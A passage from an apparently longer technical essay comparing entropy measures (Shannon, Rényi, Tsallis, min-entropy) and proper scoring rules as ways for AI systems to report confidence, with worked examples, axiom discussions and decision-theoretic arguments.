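Without an assumption about how to treat dependent outcomes, the axioms no longer single out Shannon entropy. In *A complete characterisation of conditional entropies*, Rubboli, Haapasalo and Tomamichel (2026) object that the classical axioms assume a way of averaging uncertainty that should be derived. They keep additivity, fix the unit, and require that relabelling outcomes or adding impossible ones changes nothing. They also require that mixing the probabilities, which makes them more equal, never lowers the measure. The functions that meet these conditions are all the weighted averages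 of Rényi entropies. These include Shannon entropy, but also −log₂ of the highest probability, which is 0.74 for A and 1 for B.

These axioms therefore permit either order, because the requirement about mixing constrains a pair only when mixing can turn one distribution into the other. Mixing can turn one distribution into another only if, with probabilities sorted from largest to smallest, the first's running total is at least as high as the second's at every point. A's total is higher after one answer (0.6 against 0.5), but B's is higher after two (1 against 0.7), so mixing can't turn either into the other.

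### Which of the axioms a confidence report needs

Continuity is easy to accept because systems often estimate probabilities from a few dozen samples, and one stray answer shouldn't make the reported confidence jump. Hartley entropy jumps from 1 bit to 1.58 if a third answer with a probability of one in a million joins the two in B. The probability of the leading answer is continuous too, so this axiom doesn't help in choosing between that probability and Shannon entropy.

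Requiring entropy to grow with the number n of equally likely answers is reasonable if exactly one answer is right, since the chance of picking it is 1/n. The requirement is not reasonable for questions with several right answers. In the earlier question about primes, a system that spreads its probability evenly over the 46 correct answers has an entropy of 5.5 bits, even though it is certain to answer correctly.

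Symmetry excludes confidence in a particular answer, because that depends on which answer the system gives. It also excludes measures that depend on what the answers mean. An even split between a cold and meningitis has the same entropy as one between two kinds of cold, though a doctor would treat the two cases very differently. *Measuring information beyond communication theory* (Aczél, 1984) discusses measures that depend on the subject matter as well as the probabilities.

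The ratio of entropy to its maximum possible value, which Shannon defined, is a common way to scale scores, but it violates expansibility. On a question with two options, B has a ratio of 1. If the question lists three more options and the model gives them zero probability, the ratio falls to 0.43, although the model's probabilities for the original two are unchanged. Ratios from questions with different numbers of options are therefore hard to compare.

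Additivity affects the scale more than the ranking. 2^H, an effective number of answers, is 3.41 for A and 2 for B. It ranks all distributions as entropy does, but it multiplies across independent questions, whereas entropy adds. A system that uses the score only to decide which questions to refuse will refuse the same ones with either measure. Additivity matters when a system sums uncertainties over many questions, but a user who wants the chance that every answer is right still needs the product of the confidences.

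Subadditivity is a suitable requirement for a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, but not for a measure of how likely an answer is to be right. Suppose a system answers two questions with two candidates each, and the four pairs of answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so each question's leading answer has probability 0.6. If the questions were independent, the pair would have an entropy of 1.94 bits, and both leading answers would be right 36% of the time. Dependence lowers the entropy to 1.90 bits, but it also lowers the chance that both leading answers are right to 30%.

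The argument for staging is strongest for systems that produce outputs in sequence. For a language model, the chain rule gives the entropy of whole responses as the sum of the expected entropies of the tokens, so the total is the same whether the model's vocabulary splits "David Fincher" into two tokens or five. But any function of the final answer distribution gives the same number however many steps produced it, so this argument supports staging less than it seems to. Shannon's condition also requires combining the steps with a weighted sum, and other formulas are possible. Rubboli and colleagues characterise the ones that meet their axioms. One of them takes −log₂ of the chance of guessing the second outcome correctly once the first is known, which in the birthplace example is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.

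For a single answer that is either right or wrong, the condition is hard to justify. A can be split into two stages, first whether the leading answer is right and then, if it isn't, which of the others is. The first stage has an entropy of 0.97 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit for B. The second stage has an entropy of 2 bits and occurs 40% of the time, so it adds 0.8 bits. A ends up with more entropy than B only because of this addition, which measures uncertainty about which answer is right when the system's answer is wrong. That uncertainty matters to somebody who will search for the right answer, but not to somebody who will only accept or reject the system's answer.

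Stopping after the first stage doesn't produce a usable confidence score either. The entropy of "right or wrong" is highest at a probability of 50% and falls symmetrically on either side, so an answer with a 10% chance of being right gets the same value as one with a 90% chance.

### What entropy implies about error

Shannon wrote that the theorem deriving entropy from axioms was in no way necessary for his theory and served mainly to make the definition plausible. He added: "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications." Csiszár took the same view sixty years later. He knew of one case in which axioms had led to a new measure of practical interest, and another in which they had prompted research that later found a use for a measure. He also saw value in proofs that no measure has some desired set of properties.

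Entropy sets a lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an outcome, or bits needed to store it. Identifying the outcome of B takes one question. For A, asking first about the leading answer and then halving the remaining four twice takes 1.8 questions on average, just above the entropy of 1.77. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) derives entropy without axioms by counting arrangements. Ten samples that split 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 can occur in 5,040 different orders, while ten that split 5 and 5 can occur in 252. As the number of samples grows, the logarithm of this count divided by the number of samples approaches the entropy. These results show that the outcome of A is harder to identify than that of B, but they don't show whether the leading answer is right.

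Entropy also constrains the probability of error through an inequality named after the American engineer Robert Fano. The two stages used above are enough to derive it. Let e be the probability that the leading answer is wrong, n the number of possible answers, and h(e) the entropy of the two probabilities e and 1 − e. The first stage contributes h(e). The second occurs with probability e and involves n − 1 answers, so its entropy is at most log₂(n − 1). Therefore

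H ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(n − 1).

For five answers and an entropy of 1.77 bits, the right-hand side is too small for any e below 0.4, so the error is at least 40%. A has this minimum error because its four other answers are equally likely. Entropy also sets an upper limit on the error. It is an average of surprises, and the leading answer has the smallest surprise, so that answer's probability is at least 2^(−H) and the error is at most 1 − 2^(−H).

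Distributions with the same entropy can lie anywhere between these limits. Suppose a question has one answer with probability 0.83 and four with 0.0425 each. Its entropy is 1.00 bit, the same as B's, but its leading answer is right 83% of the time, while B's is right only 50% of the time. A user who sees "1 bit" can't tell which of the two questions it describes.

The minimum error also depends on n, the number of possible answers, which is seldom known when a model writes free text. With a million possible answers instead of five, 1.77 bits would be consistent with an error as low as 7%. Shannon entropy is also not the only measure of spread that bounds the error, and Csiszár lists others that researchers have used for this purpose.

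Fano's inequality also assumes that the probabilities match how likely each answer is to be true, and a model's answer distribution may not. For example, a model that gives the same false answer in every sample has an entropy of 0 and an error rate of 100%.

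## Entropies with weaker axioms and the argument from dependence

The chain rule singles out Shannon entropy, but a report about one answer hardly needs that rule. Weakening it leads to other entropies, most of which have an adjustable parameter called the order. The order sets how much weight likely answers get, and it determines which of questions A and B ranks as more uncertain. Some physicists argue that systems with strongly dependent parts need one of these entropies instead of Shannon's, and a language model that works through a task in many linked steps may look like such a system.

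### Rényi and Tsallis entropies

Both families start from the same sum. Raise every probability to a power α, the order, and add the results. At order 2 the sum for A is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, and the sum for B is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The two entropies convert this sum differently:

R_α = log₂(Σ_i p_i^α) / (1 − α)  (Rényi)

T_α = (1 − Σ_i p_i^α) / (α − 1)  (Tsallis).

As Korbel recounts, the second formula first appeared in information theory, and the physicist Constantino Tsallis later built a version of statistical mechanics on it. Both formulas give zero divided by zero at α = 1, but their limit as α approaches 1 is Shannon entropy, in bits for Rényi and with natural logarithms for Tsallis.

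Some orders have their own names. Rényi entropy of order 0 is Hartley entropy, the logarithm of the number of possible answers. At order 2, the sum is the probability that two independent samples agree, so the Rényi version is called collision entropy. The Tsallis version, quadratic entropy, is the probability that the two samples differ. As the order grows without limit, the largest probability dominates the sum, and Rényi entropy approaches min-entropy, −log₂ of that probability.

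| Order | Rényi, A | Rényi, B | Tsallis, A | Tsallis, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 1.77 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.290 | 0.292 |
| ∞ | 0.74 | 1 | – | – |

Question A is more uncertain than question B up to an order of about 3.8, and B is more uncertain at higher orders. In *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition*, Crupi, Nelson and colleagues suggest that a low order suits someone early in an inquiry who wants to shorten a long list of candidates, while a very high order suits someone about to pick an answer who cares only about the chance of error.

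### What happens to the axioms

Of Khinchin's four axioms, Tsallis entropies of positive order keep continuity, the maximum for equally likely outcomes and expansibility. They replace the chain rule with a version that raises the weights to the power α. If we split A into the same two stages as before, first whether the leading answer is right and then which of the others is, the rule becomes

T_α(A) = T_α(0.6, 0.4) + 0.4^α · T_α(¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

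This explains why the ranking flips. A has more Shannon entropy than B only because of its second stage, and a higher order shrinks the weight of that stage. The weight is 0.4 at order 1, 0.16 at order 2 and about 0.026 at order 4. At order 4 the first stage contributes 0.282 and the second only 0.008, which together fall short of B's 0.292.

Changing the weights also breaks additivity. For two independent outcomes X and Y,

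T_α(X, Y) = T_α(X) + T_α(Y) + (1 − α)·T_α(X)·T_α(Y),

so the joint entropy is higher than the sum at orders below 1 and lower at orders above 1.

Rényi entropies are additive for independent outcomes but do not satisfy the weighted-sum rule. At order 2, the first stage of A has a Rényi entropy of 0.94 bits and the second has 2 bits. Adding the first to 0.4 times the second gives 1.74 bits, but the entropy of A at that order is 1.32 bits.

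Hartley entropy also loses continuity, as its jump in the previous section showed. Crupi and colleagues say that continuity fails at infinite order too. That seems to be a mistake, because a small change in the probabilities changes the largest of them only slightly, so min-entropy is continuous.

The order also affects how well a system can estimate the measure from samples. Low orders depend on rare answers, which small samples often miss. Ten samples from A contain 3.6 of its five answers on average, so a Hartley entropy computed from them is usually too low. Computing it from token probabilities doesn't help, because a language model gives every token some probability above zero, and Hartley entropy would then count every possible answer. Order 2 is much easier to estimate, because the share of sample pairs that agree is an unbiased estimate of Σ p² for any sample size of two or more.

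### Majorization

The choice of entropy order matters for A and B because neither distribution majorizes the other. A distribution P majorizes Q if P's running totals, compared as in the previous section, are never below Q's. When P majorizes Q, every Rényi and Tsallis entropy is at least as high for Q as for P.

The proof relies on two classical theorems that Rubboli and colleagues cite. Together, the theorems imply that if P majorizes Q, then Q is a weighted average of reorderings of P. For example, (0.9, 0.1) majorizes (0.7, 0.3), which equals 0.75 times (0.9, 0.1) plus 0.25 times (0.1, 0.9). Reordering a distribution doesn't change its entropy. Tsallis entropies of positive order are concave, which means that the entropy of a weighted average of distributions is never below the weighted average of their entropies. Q's Tsallis entropy is therefore at least as high as P's. Rényi entropy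 rises whenever Tsallis entropy of the same order does, so Q's Rényi entropy is also at least as high as P's.

With only two possible answers, one of any two distributions always majorizes the other, so the entropy's order can't affect how a system ranks yes-or-no questions by uncertainty.

Entropies can disagree about which distribution is more uncertain with as few as three possible answers. Crupi and colleagues consider an infection with three possible causes, whose probabilities are either (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) or (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). Shannon entropy rates the second distribution as more uncertain, at 1.18 bits against 1.12, while quadratic entropy rates the first as more uncertain, at 0.52 against 0.47. The ranking of this pair reverses between orders 1 and 2, but the ranking of A and B reverses between orders 3 and 4, so no single order separates measures sensitive to the leading answer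 from measures sensitive to the rest.

Rubboli and colleagues also cite a partial converse. If P has strictly lower Rényi entropy than Q at every order from 0 to infinity, then enough independent copies of P jointly majorize the same number of copies of Q, even if one copy of P doesn't majorize one copy of Q. A and B fail this condition because which one has lower entropy depends on the order. With a thousand independent questions like A and a thousand like B, the choice of measure would still determine which set is more uncertain.

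### Same ranking, different averages

Rényi and Tsallis entropies of the same order are functions of the same sum, and both rise with uncertainty, so they always rank single questions alike. A system that refuses the 20% of questions with the highest Tsallis entropy of order 2 would refuse the same ones if it used Rényi entropy of order 2.

Crupi and colleagues prove this for a wider family, the Sharma–Mittal entropies, which have a second parameter called the degree. The order alone determines the ranking. The degree is 1 for Rényi entropies and equals the order for Tsallis entropies. It matters when someone averages or combines entropies.

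Suppose an assistant has two candidate answers, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and can ask the user a clarifying question. Half the time the reply will show which answer is right, and half the time it will leave the two equally likely. The probability of error, 1 minus the largest probability, is 0.25 before the reply and averages 0.25 after it, so the question doesn't improve an immediate choice. Min-entropy ranks distributions exactly as the probability of error does, yet it rises from 0.415 bits before the reply to an average of 0.5 bits after it. An assistant that chose its questions by average min-entropy would therefore prefer not to hear the reply.

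According to Crupi and colleagues, Rényi entropies of order above 1 are not generally concave, and any entropy that isn't concave can make information look harmful on average. They don't include concavity in their definition of an entropy because researchers in some fields see no intuitive reason to require it. But the lack of concavity is a serious defect for a system that uses the measure to decide what to ask or look up.

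Rubboli and colleagues avoid it by changing how the averaging works. Among their axioms for the uncertainty about X given side information Y is that discarding or scrambling Y never lowers it. They prove that the functions meeting all their axioms are weighted averages, or limits, of a general form whose simplest case is

H(X given Y) = (1/t) · log₂ Σ_y P(y) · 2^(t·R_α(X given Y = y)).

The parameter t controls the averaging, and only some combinations of t and α are allowed. As t approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average, which breaks the axiom for min-entropy, as in the example of the clarifying question. With t = −1, the formula for min-entropy becomes the guessing formula from the birthplace example. For the clarifying question, the average chance of guessing correctly is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which gives 0.415 bits, the same as before the question.

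Under Tsallis entropy, the value of learning a fact can depend on how finely the possible answers are divided. Crupi and colleagues illustrate this with a pack of 52 cards. Learning the suit of a hidden card removes 2 bits of Shannon entropy, whether the goal is to identify the suit or the exact card. Quadratic entropy falls from 0.75 to 0 if the goal is the suit, but only from 0.981 to 0.923 if the goal is the card, so the same fact is worth 13 times as much when the goal is the suit. Crupi and colleagues think a test that settles the matter completely should count for more, which favours degrees above 1. But the dependence is a problem for an AI system that must compare the value of looking something up across different tasks.

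### Which order fits human choices

Crupi and colleagues also examined which entropies fit the way people search for information. They reanalysed experiments in which participants learned to classify pictures of plankton into two species by the eye and the claw, with feedback after each attempt. The experimenters then hid both features and asked which one would be more useful to see.

In one scenario, 70% of the specimens belonged to one species and the rest to another. The first feature identified the rarer species with certainty 7% of the time and otherwise left the odds at about 75 to 25 in favour of the more common one. The second identified the more common species with certainty 40% of the time and otherwise left the odds even. The second feature reduces Shannon entropy more, from 0.88 bits to an average of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for the first. But the second feature never changes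 the best guess, so the probability of error stays at 30%, while the first cuts it to 23%. Of 28 participants, 23 chose the first feature.

Across eight such scenarios, the entropies that best predicted the majority's choice had an order of 4 or more and a degree close to 2, which makes them similar to the probability of error. The evidence is modest, because each scenario had 9 to 29 participants. Participants had also been rewarded for correct classification during training, so it isn't surprising that they searched for information that would improve their next guess.

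Other tasks distinguish less clearly between measures. In Wason's selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". In a probabilistic model of the task, Shannon and quadratic entropy both ranked the cards exactly as people's choices did. The ranking from an entropy of order 0, under which only cards that might refute the rule outright have value, had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's. When experimenters described the odds in words and numbers instead of letting people learn them from experience, individual choices were noisy, and a wide range of entropies, including Shannon's, fitted the majority.

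All of these experiments tested what people wanted to find out, not how uncertain a list of probabilities seemed to them. They support a high order for someone about to choose an answer, but they don't establish that users would read a displayed "uncertainty" that way.

### The argument from dependence

The usual argument for Tsallis entropy comes from physics. Thermodynamic entropy is normally extensive, meaning it grows in proportion to the size of the system, so a quantity such as entropy per particle makes sense. If a system has N independent parts, each with two equally likely states, then the whole system has W = 2^N equally likely states, and its Shannon entropy, log₂ W, is N bits.

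Strong dependence can rule out most combinations of states. Suppose W grows only as a power of the size, W = N^b. Shannon entropy is then b·log₂ N, which grows ever more slowly. The Tsallis entropy of W equally likely states is

T_α = (W^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α),

and with W = N^b the exponent of N is b(1 − α). Setting this exponent to 1 gives α = 1 − 1/b, and at that order Tsallis entropy grows in proportion to N. So a dependent system can have an extensive entropy, provided that the entropy isn't additive for independent systems.

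An AI system could have this structure. For example, mistakes in a calculation of N steps might always come in one unbroken stretch, with every such pattern, including the one without mistakes, equally likely. There are then N(N + 1)/2 + 1 patterns, or 56 for 10 steps and 5,051 for 100. Between those two lengths, Shannon entropy rises from 5.8 to 12.3 bits. Because the number of patterns grows roughly as N², the suitable order is ½, and Tsallis entropy of that order rises from about 13 to 140.

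The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on requiring entropy to grow linearly with the number of steps. There are reasons to require this in thermodynamics, but they don't apply to a confidence report. Thirteen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right pattern among 5,051, while a hundred independent steps would take a hundred questions. Shannon entropy grows slowly here because the uncertainty grows slowly. Linear growth would also require changing the order with the task, for example to 2/3 when the number of patterns grows as N³, and values of different orders are not on a common scale.

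Korbel derives Shannon entropy by counting arrangements, assuming independent sampling. Other ways of generating arrangements can lead to other entropies. Answers that a model gives in separate sessions are independent draws from its answer distribution, though they are not independent evidence about the truth. His derivation therefore supports Shannon entropy for repeated samples, and the case for another entropy could apply only to linked steps within one task. Korbel also shows that different entropies can lead to the same distribution under different constraints, so the shape of a distribution doesn't determine which entropy is right.

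### Two yes-or-no outputs

The smallest test of the argument has two outputs, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". They may be independent, always agree, or agree 87% of the time.

| | Shannon (bits) | Tsallis, order 2 | Tsallis, order ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the separate entropies | 2 | 1 | 1.66 |
| Joint entropy, independent | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Joint entropy, 87% agreement | 1.56 | 0.61 | 1.66 |
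| Joint entropy, always agree | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Joint Shannon entropy already reflects dependence between outputs because, by subadditivity, it is less than the sum of the separate entropies when the outputs are dependent. Entropies mislead about dependent outputs only if someone adds the separate values as though the outputs were independent.

Tsallis entropy also falls with dependence, but its joint value no longer equals the sum when the outputs are independent. At order 2 the joint value is below the sum even then, so a shortfall doesn't show that the outputs are dependent. At order ½ the joint value equals the sum when the outputs agree 87% of the time. A dependent pair can "need" a non-additive entropy in the sense that a particular order makes the joint value equal the sum, but choosing that order requires already knowing how strong the dependence is. If the outputs always agree,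 no order works, because the pair then has the same distribution, and so the same entropy, as one output alone.

Dependence can also make an error more likely while it lowers Shannon entropy. In the earlier example of two questions whose four pairs of answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, dependence cut the chance that both leading answers are right from 36% to 30%. Min-entropy rises, as it should, from 1.47 bits for the two questions added together to 1.74 bits for the pair. This is a better reason than extensivity to depart from Shannon entropy, but it favours min-entropy, which is additive and depends only on the largest probability, and does not support Tsallis entropy.

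### The dispute over the Shore–Johnson axioms

Another argument about dependence concerns how to choose a distribution when information is incomplete. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing, from all distributions that fit the information, the one with the highest entropy. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson published axioms for this kind of inference and concluded that the entropy must be Shannon's. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, list five:

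1. The information leads to a single distribution.
2. A change of variables makes no difference.
3. Two independent systems can be treated separately or jointly with the same result.
4. The same holds for separate subsets of a system's states.
5. Without any information, the result is the uniform distribution.

In 2013, Steve Pressé and colleagues used these axioms to argue that maximising a non-additive entropy, such as Tsallis entropy, introduces correlations that the data don't support. For example, suppose a system knows only that each of two answers has an 80% chance of being right. Maximising Shannon entropy makes the answers independent, so both are right with probability 64% and both are wrong with probability 4%. Maximising Tsallis entropy of order 2 minimises the sum of squared probabilities, which gives 60% for both right and 20% for each of the two ways in which just one is right.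 That leaves 0% for both wrong, although nothing the system knows rules out a double error.

Tsallis replied that the axioms presuppose independence and therefore don't suit systems whose parts are strongly correlated. Others had found a gap in the original proof. As Somazzi and Garlaschelli explain, Shore and Johnson applied the third axiom to any two systems about which there is separate information. But having separate information about two systems doesn't make them independent. The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink showed that without this extra assumption the axioms permit any increasing function of

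U_α = (Σ_i p_i^α)^(1/(1−α)),

for any positive order. Petr Jizba and Jan Korbel supported this reading in 2019. They also showed that Khinchin's axioms lead to the same family if a generalised form of addition replaces the plus sign in the chain rule.

U_α is an effective number of answers. At order 2 it is 2.5 for A and 2 for B. Rényi entropy is its logarithm and Tsallis entropy is another increasing function of it, so the axioms permit both. The axioms also can't be used to choose between the two entropies, because both reach their maximum at the same distribution. Rényi entropy of order 2 therefore also gives a 0% chance of a double error, even though it is additive. The unsupported correlation comes from the order, not from non-additivity. This weakens the objection to Tsallis entropy in particular but extends it to every order other than 1.

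Tsallis is right that independence is an assumption, but for a confidence report it is a safer default than the alternative in this example, where a system would be certain that its two answers can't both be wrong. A different order might suit answers with a known kind of dependence, but putting that dependence into the joint probabilities would be simpler.

### An axiom that selects Rényi entropy

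Somazzi and Garlaschelli propose narrowing Uffink's family with the axiom that a completely uninformative distribution must give no information about the order, so its entropy must be the same at every order. If five answers are equally likely, U_α is 5 at every order. Rényi entropy is then always log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, while Tsallis entropy is 0.80 at order 2 and 0.48 at order 3. An entropy meets the axiom only if the function applied to U_α doesn't depend on the order. Since the result must also approach Shannon entropy at order 1, the function has to be the logarithm, which leaves the Rényi entropies.

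Somazzi and Garlaschelli adopt the axiom because they want to estimate the order from data by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter that makes the observed data most probable. Uniform data fit every order equally well and shouldn't favour any of them. Under the axiom, the maximised average log-likelihood always equals minus the Shannon entropy of the inferred distribution, even when that distribution maximises a Rényi entropy of another order, so Shannon entropy can still be used to compare the fitted models.

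This selects the Rényi family but does not settle how questions A and B compare, because Rényi entropies of different orders disagree. Estimating the order from data would not settle it either. The estimate would describe which distributions occur in some system, while the order in a confidence report should reflect how much the user cares about unlikely answers.

### Coupled entropy and language-model agents

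Nelson (2025), in *On the uniqueness of the coupled entropy*, rejects both Rényi and Tsallis entropy as generalisations of Shannon's. Nelson considers heavy-tailed distributions of continuous quantities, in which extreme values are fairly common. Such a distribution has a scale σ and a shape κ that sets how heavy the tail is. For one standard example, a type of Pareto distribution, the Shannon entropy is 1 + ln σ + κ. Raising κ from 0 to 2 therefore adds as much entropy as multiplying the scale by more than seven, and the tail soon dominates the measure.

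Nelson requires an entropy to match the density of the distribution at one scale length from its starting point or centre, after conversion by a generalised logarithm. He claims that only his coupled entropy does so. As with Shannon's theorem, the uniqueness depends on accepting the requirement. The requirement might be relevant to a model that predicts financial losses or waiting times, but it has no obvious application to a list of separate answers, because a distribution over answers such as "Paris" and "Lyon" has no scale or tail.

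*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) says that Rényi and Tsallis entropies may be worth investigating for agents, which are language-model systems that use tools and work through tasks over many turns. It also proposes investigating informational energy, Σ p². The paper argues by analogy with complex physical systems, because agents have long-range interactions and a memory that changes as they work. It doesn't derive the order of the entropy from how the number of an agent's possible histories grows with the number of turns, which the argument from extensivity would require.

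The suggestion also fits poorly with the rest of their framework, which uses the chain rule to add up an agent's uncertainty turn by turn. Tsallis entropy would need the modified weights, and Rényi entropy would need a different formula for combining turns. Oh and colleagues' pilot study compares log-likelihood, the Shannon entropy of the tokens and stated confidence, so it provides no evidence that another entropy predicts an agent's failures better. Comparing their three alternatives at order 2 on single outputs wouldn't provide any either, because collision entropy, quadratic entropy and informational energy all depend only on Σ p² and would rank the outputs identically, except that informational energy would reverse the ranking. An informative test would have to vary the order of the entropy or compare ways of combining the turns.

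## Uncertainty as expected loss

An entropy's order sets how much unlikely answers count, but the axioms do not determine which order to use. Decision theory offers a way to choose. It assigns a loss to each wrong report or choice and measures uncertainty as the lowest expected loss the system can achieve. Different losses lead to different measures, including several from the previous sections.

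### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a reported probability once the true answer is known. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950 to assess weather forecasts. If a system reports probability q for a claim, its Brier score is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false.

Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. A system that reports 0.9 pays 0.01 with probability 0.7 and 0.81 with probability 0.3, an expected penalty of 0.25. A system that reports 0.7 pays 0.09 or 0.49, which averages 0.21. For a true chance p, the expected penalty is

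p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report, q = p, minimizes the expected penalty. A rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification*, points out that many standard losses in machine learning are proper scores.

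Some natural penalties are not proper. If the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome, a system with a 0.7 chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1. A system trained on that penalty would learn to claim certainty whenever its chance of being right exceeded one half.

The log score is −log₂ of the reported probability of the true answer. It is strictly proper. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.88 bits for reporting 0.7 and 1.10 bits for reporting 0.9. Zero-one loss is 1 if the report's leading answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. It is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same leading answer and therefore the same expected penalty.

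### From a penalty to a measure

Even an honest report has an expected penalty, and its size depends on how spread out the probabilities are. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, build a family of uncertainty measures on this fact. If ℓ(p, y) is the penalty for reporting the distribution p when y is the true answer, the measure is

H(p) = Σ_y p_y · ℓ(p, y).

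For the log score, the expected loss is Shannon entropy. For several candidate answers, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all of them, giving 1 − 2p_y + Σ_k p_k² when y is the true answer. Averaging over y gives 1 − Σ_k p_k², the quadratic entropy of the previous section, which machine-learning researchers call Gini impurity. For zero-one loss, the expected loss is 1 minus the highest probability.

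| Penalty | Lowest expected penalty | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | Shannon entropy | 1.77 | 1 |
| Brier score | Gini impurity | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Zero-one loss | 1 − highest probability | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Each row corresponds to a decision. Zero-one loss describes someone who commits to the leading answer and is wrong 40% of the time on A and 50% on B. Gini impurity is the error rate of someone who guesses at random in proportion to the probabilities, and so often picks one of A's four unlikely answers. The log score suits an investor who repeatedly divides a whole budget among the answers and keeps only the share placed on the true one. The shares kept in each round multiply, so their logarithms add. With the best division, the investor keeps about 29% of the budget in a typical round of A and 50% in a round of B.

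The ranking reverses because the random guesser and the investor both do worse when A's remaining 40% is spread over four answers, while someone who commits to the leading answer loses the same amount whichever of the others is true. Other decisions give other measures. For example, if a user may try two answers, the measure is the chance that both are wrong, which is 0.3 for A and 0 for B.

Measures built this way never rise on average when the user receives new information. The expected loss of any fixed choice is linear in the probabilities, so the minimum over choices is concave. A user who can ignore free information therefore never expects to lose by receiving it. Min-entropy can rise on average, as the earlier example of the clarifying question showed.

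Conversely, a penalty can be built from any concave measure of uncertainty, as the American statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971. The penalty is read from the tangent to the measure's curve at the reported probability. It is the tangent's height at probability 1 if the claim is true, and at probability 0 if it is false. For the curve p(1 − p) and a report of 0.9, the tangent has height 0.01 at 1 and 0.81 at 0, which are the Brier penalties. At 0.7 its height is 0.25, the expected penalty calculated above. A tangent to a concave curve is never below the curve, so no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one.

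Every Tsallis entropy of positive order is concave, so each is the lowest expected penalty under some proper scoring rule. Thinking in terms of loss therefore leaves more than one measure to choose from, but it lets us choose by comparing losses instead of axioms. Losses are easier to discuss with the people who will bear them.

### The log score and locality

With three or more possible answers, the log score is the only strictly proper rule whose penalty depends solely on the probability given to the true answer, apart from changes of unit and starting point. Statisticians call this property locality. In 1966, Emir Shuford and colleagues published a proof that the log score is the only such rule.

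The proof is short when the penalty f(q_y) is smooth. The honest report, q_i = p_i, can minimise the expected penalty Σ p_i f(q_i), with the q_i summing to 1, only if p_i · f′(p_i) is the same for every answer i. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one answer to another would lower the expected penalty. With three or more answers, two of the probabilities can take any positive values that sum to less than 1, so x · f′(x) must be constant, and only a logarithm has that property. With two answers, the probabilities are x and 1 − x, so the condition requires only that x · f′(x) = (1 − x) · f′(1 − x). Many functions satisfy this, including the Brier score.

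With more than two possible answers, the Brier score is not local, meaning that it also depends on how the system divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris" and a system gave it 0.6. If the remaining 0.4 went to "Lyon", the penalty is 0.32, but if "Lyon" and "Toulouse" got 0.2 each, it is 0.24. One argument for the log score is that the system gave the correct answer the same probability in both cases and so deserves the same penalty.

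Under a local score, however, a report whose leading answer is wrong can beat one whose leading answer is right. Suppose one report gives the true answer a probability of 0.40 and a single rival 0.60, while another gives the true answer 0.35 and each of five rivals 0.13. The first report gets the better log score (1.32 bits against 1.51) because the log score depends only on the true answer's probability. The second gets the better Brier score (0.51 against 0.72), which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the rivals. Anyone who acts on the leading answer has reason to reject locality.

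The log score also gives an infinite penalty to a system that assigns probability 0 to something that happens, and no number of good reports can offset it. And the theorem doesn't apply to confidence in a single answer, because there are only two outcomes, right and wrong.

### Accuracy dominance

Scoring rules also support an argument for coherence that doesn't involve bets. De Finetti gave a version for the Brier score, and in 1998 the American philosopher James Joyce turned it into a defence of probabilistic belief. The penalty serves as a measure of inaccuracy, and the test is whether some other set of confidences would be more accurate whatever the truth is.

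The earlier agent has confidences of 0.6 and 0.5 in two claims, exactly one of which is true. Its total Brier penalty is 0.41 if the first claim is true and 0.61 if the second is. Confidences of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower the penalty in both cases, to 0.405 and 0.605, so the agent could have known without any evidence that it was less accurate than it needed to be.

Plotting the two confidences as a point on a plane shows why this always works. The possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coherent confidences lie on the line between them, and the Brier penalty is the squared distance to the truth. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings the agent closer to both truths. In 2009, Joel Predd and colleagues extended the result to every continuous, strictly proper rule. No alternative to coherent confidences has a lower penalty in every case. Such an alternative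 would also have a lower expected penalty by the agent's own probabilities, which strict propriety rules out.

The argument depends on the penalty. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true, and the penalty for each confidence is its distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false. Confidences of one third in each claim receive a total penalty of 4/3, while confidences of 0 in all three receive a total of 1, so an incoherent set does better than a coherent one. The defender must therefore insist on strictly proper penalties, under which anyone whose beliefs follow a probability distribution expects a lower penalty from reporting that distribution than from reporting anything else. Critics reply that this requirement favours coherent beliefs from the start. Joyce answers that any distribution could be the right one for somebody who knows the chances, as with a loaded die,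 so a measure of accuracy shouldn't exclude it in advance. That is a good reason to accept the requirement, though it adds a premise that not everyone accepts.

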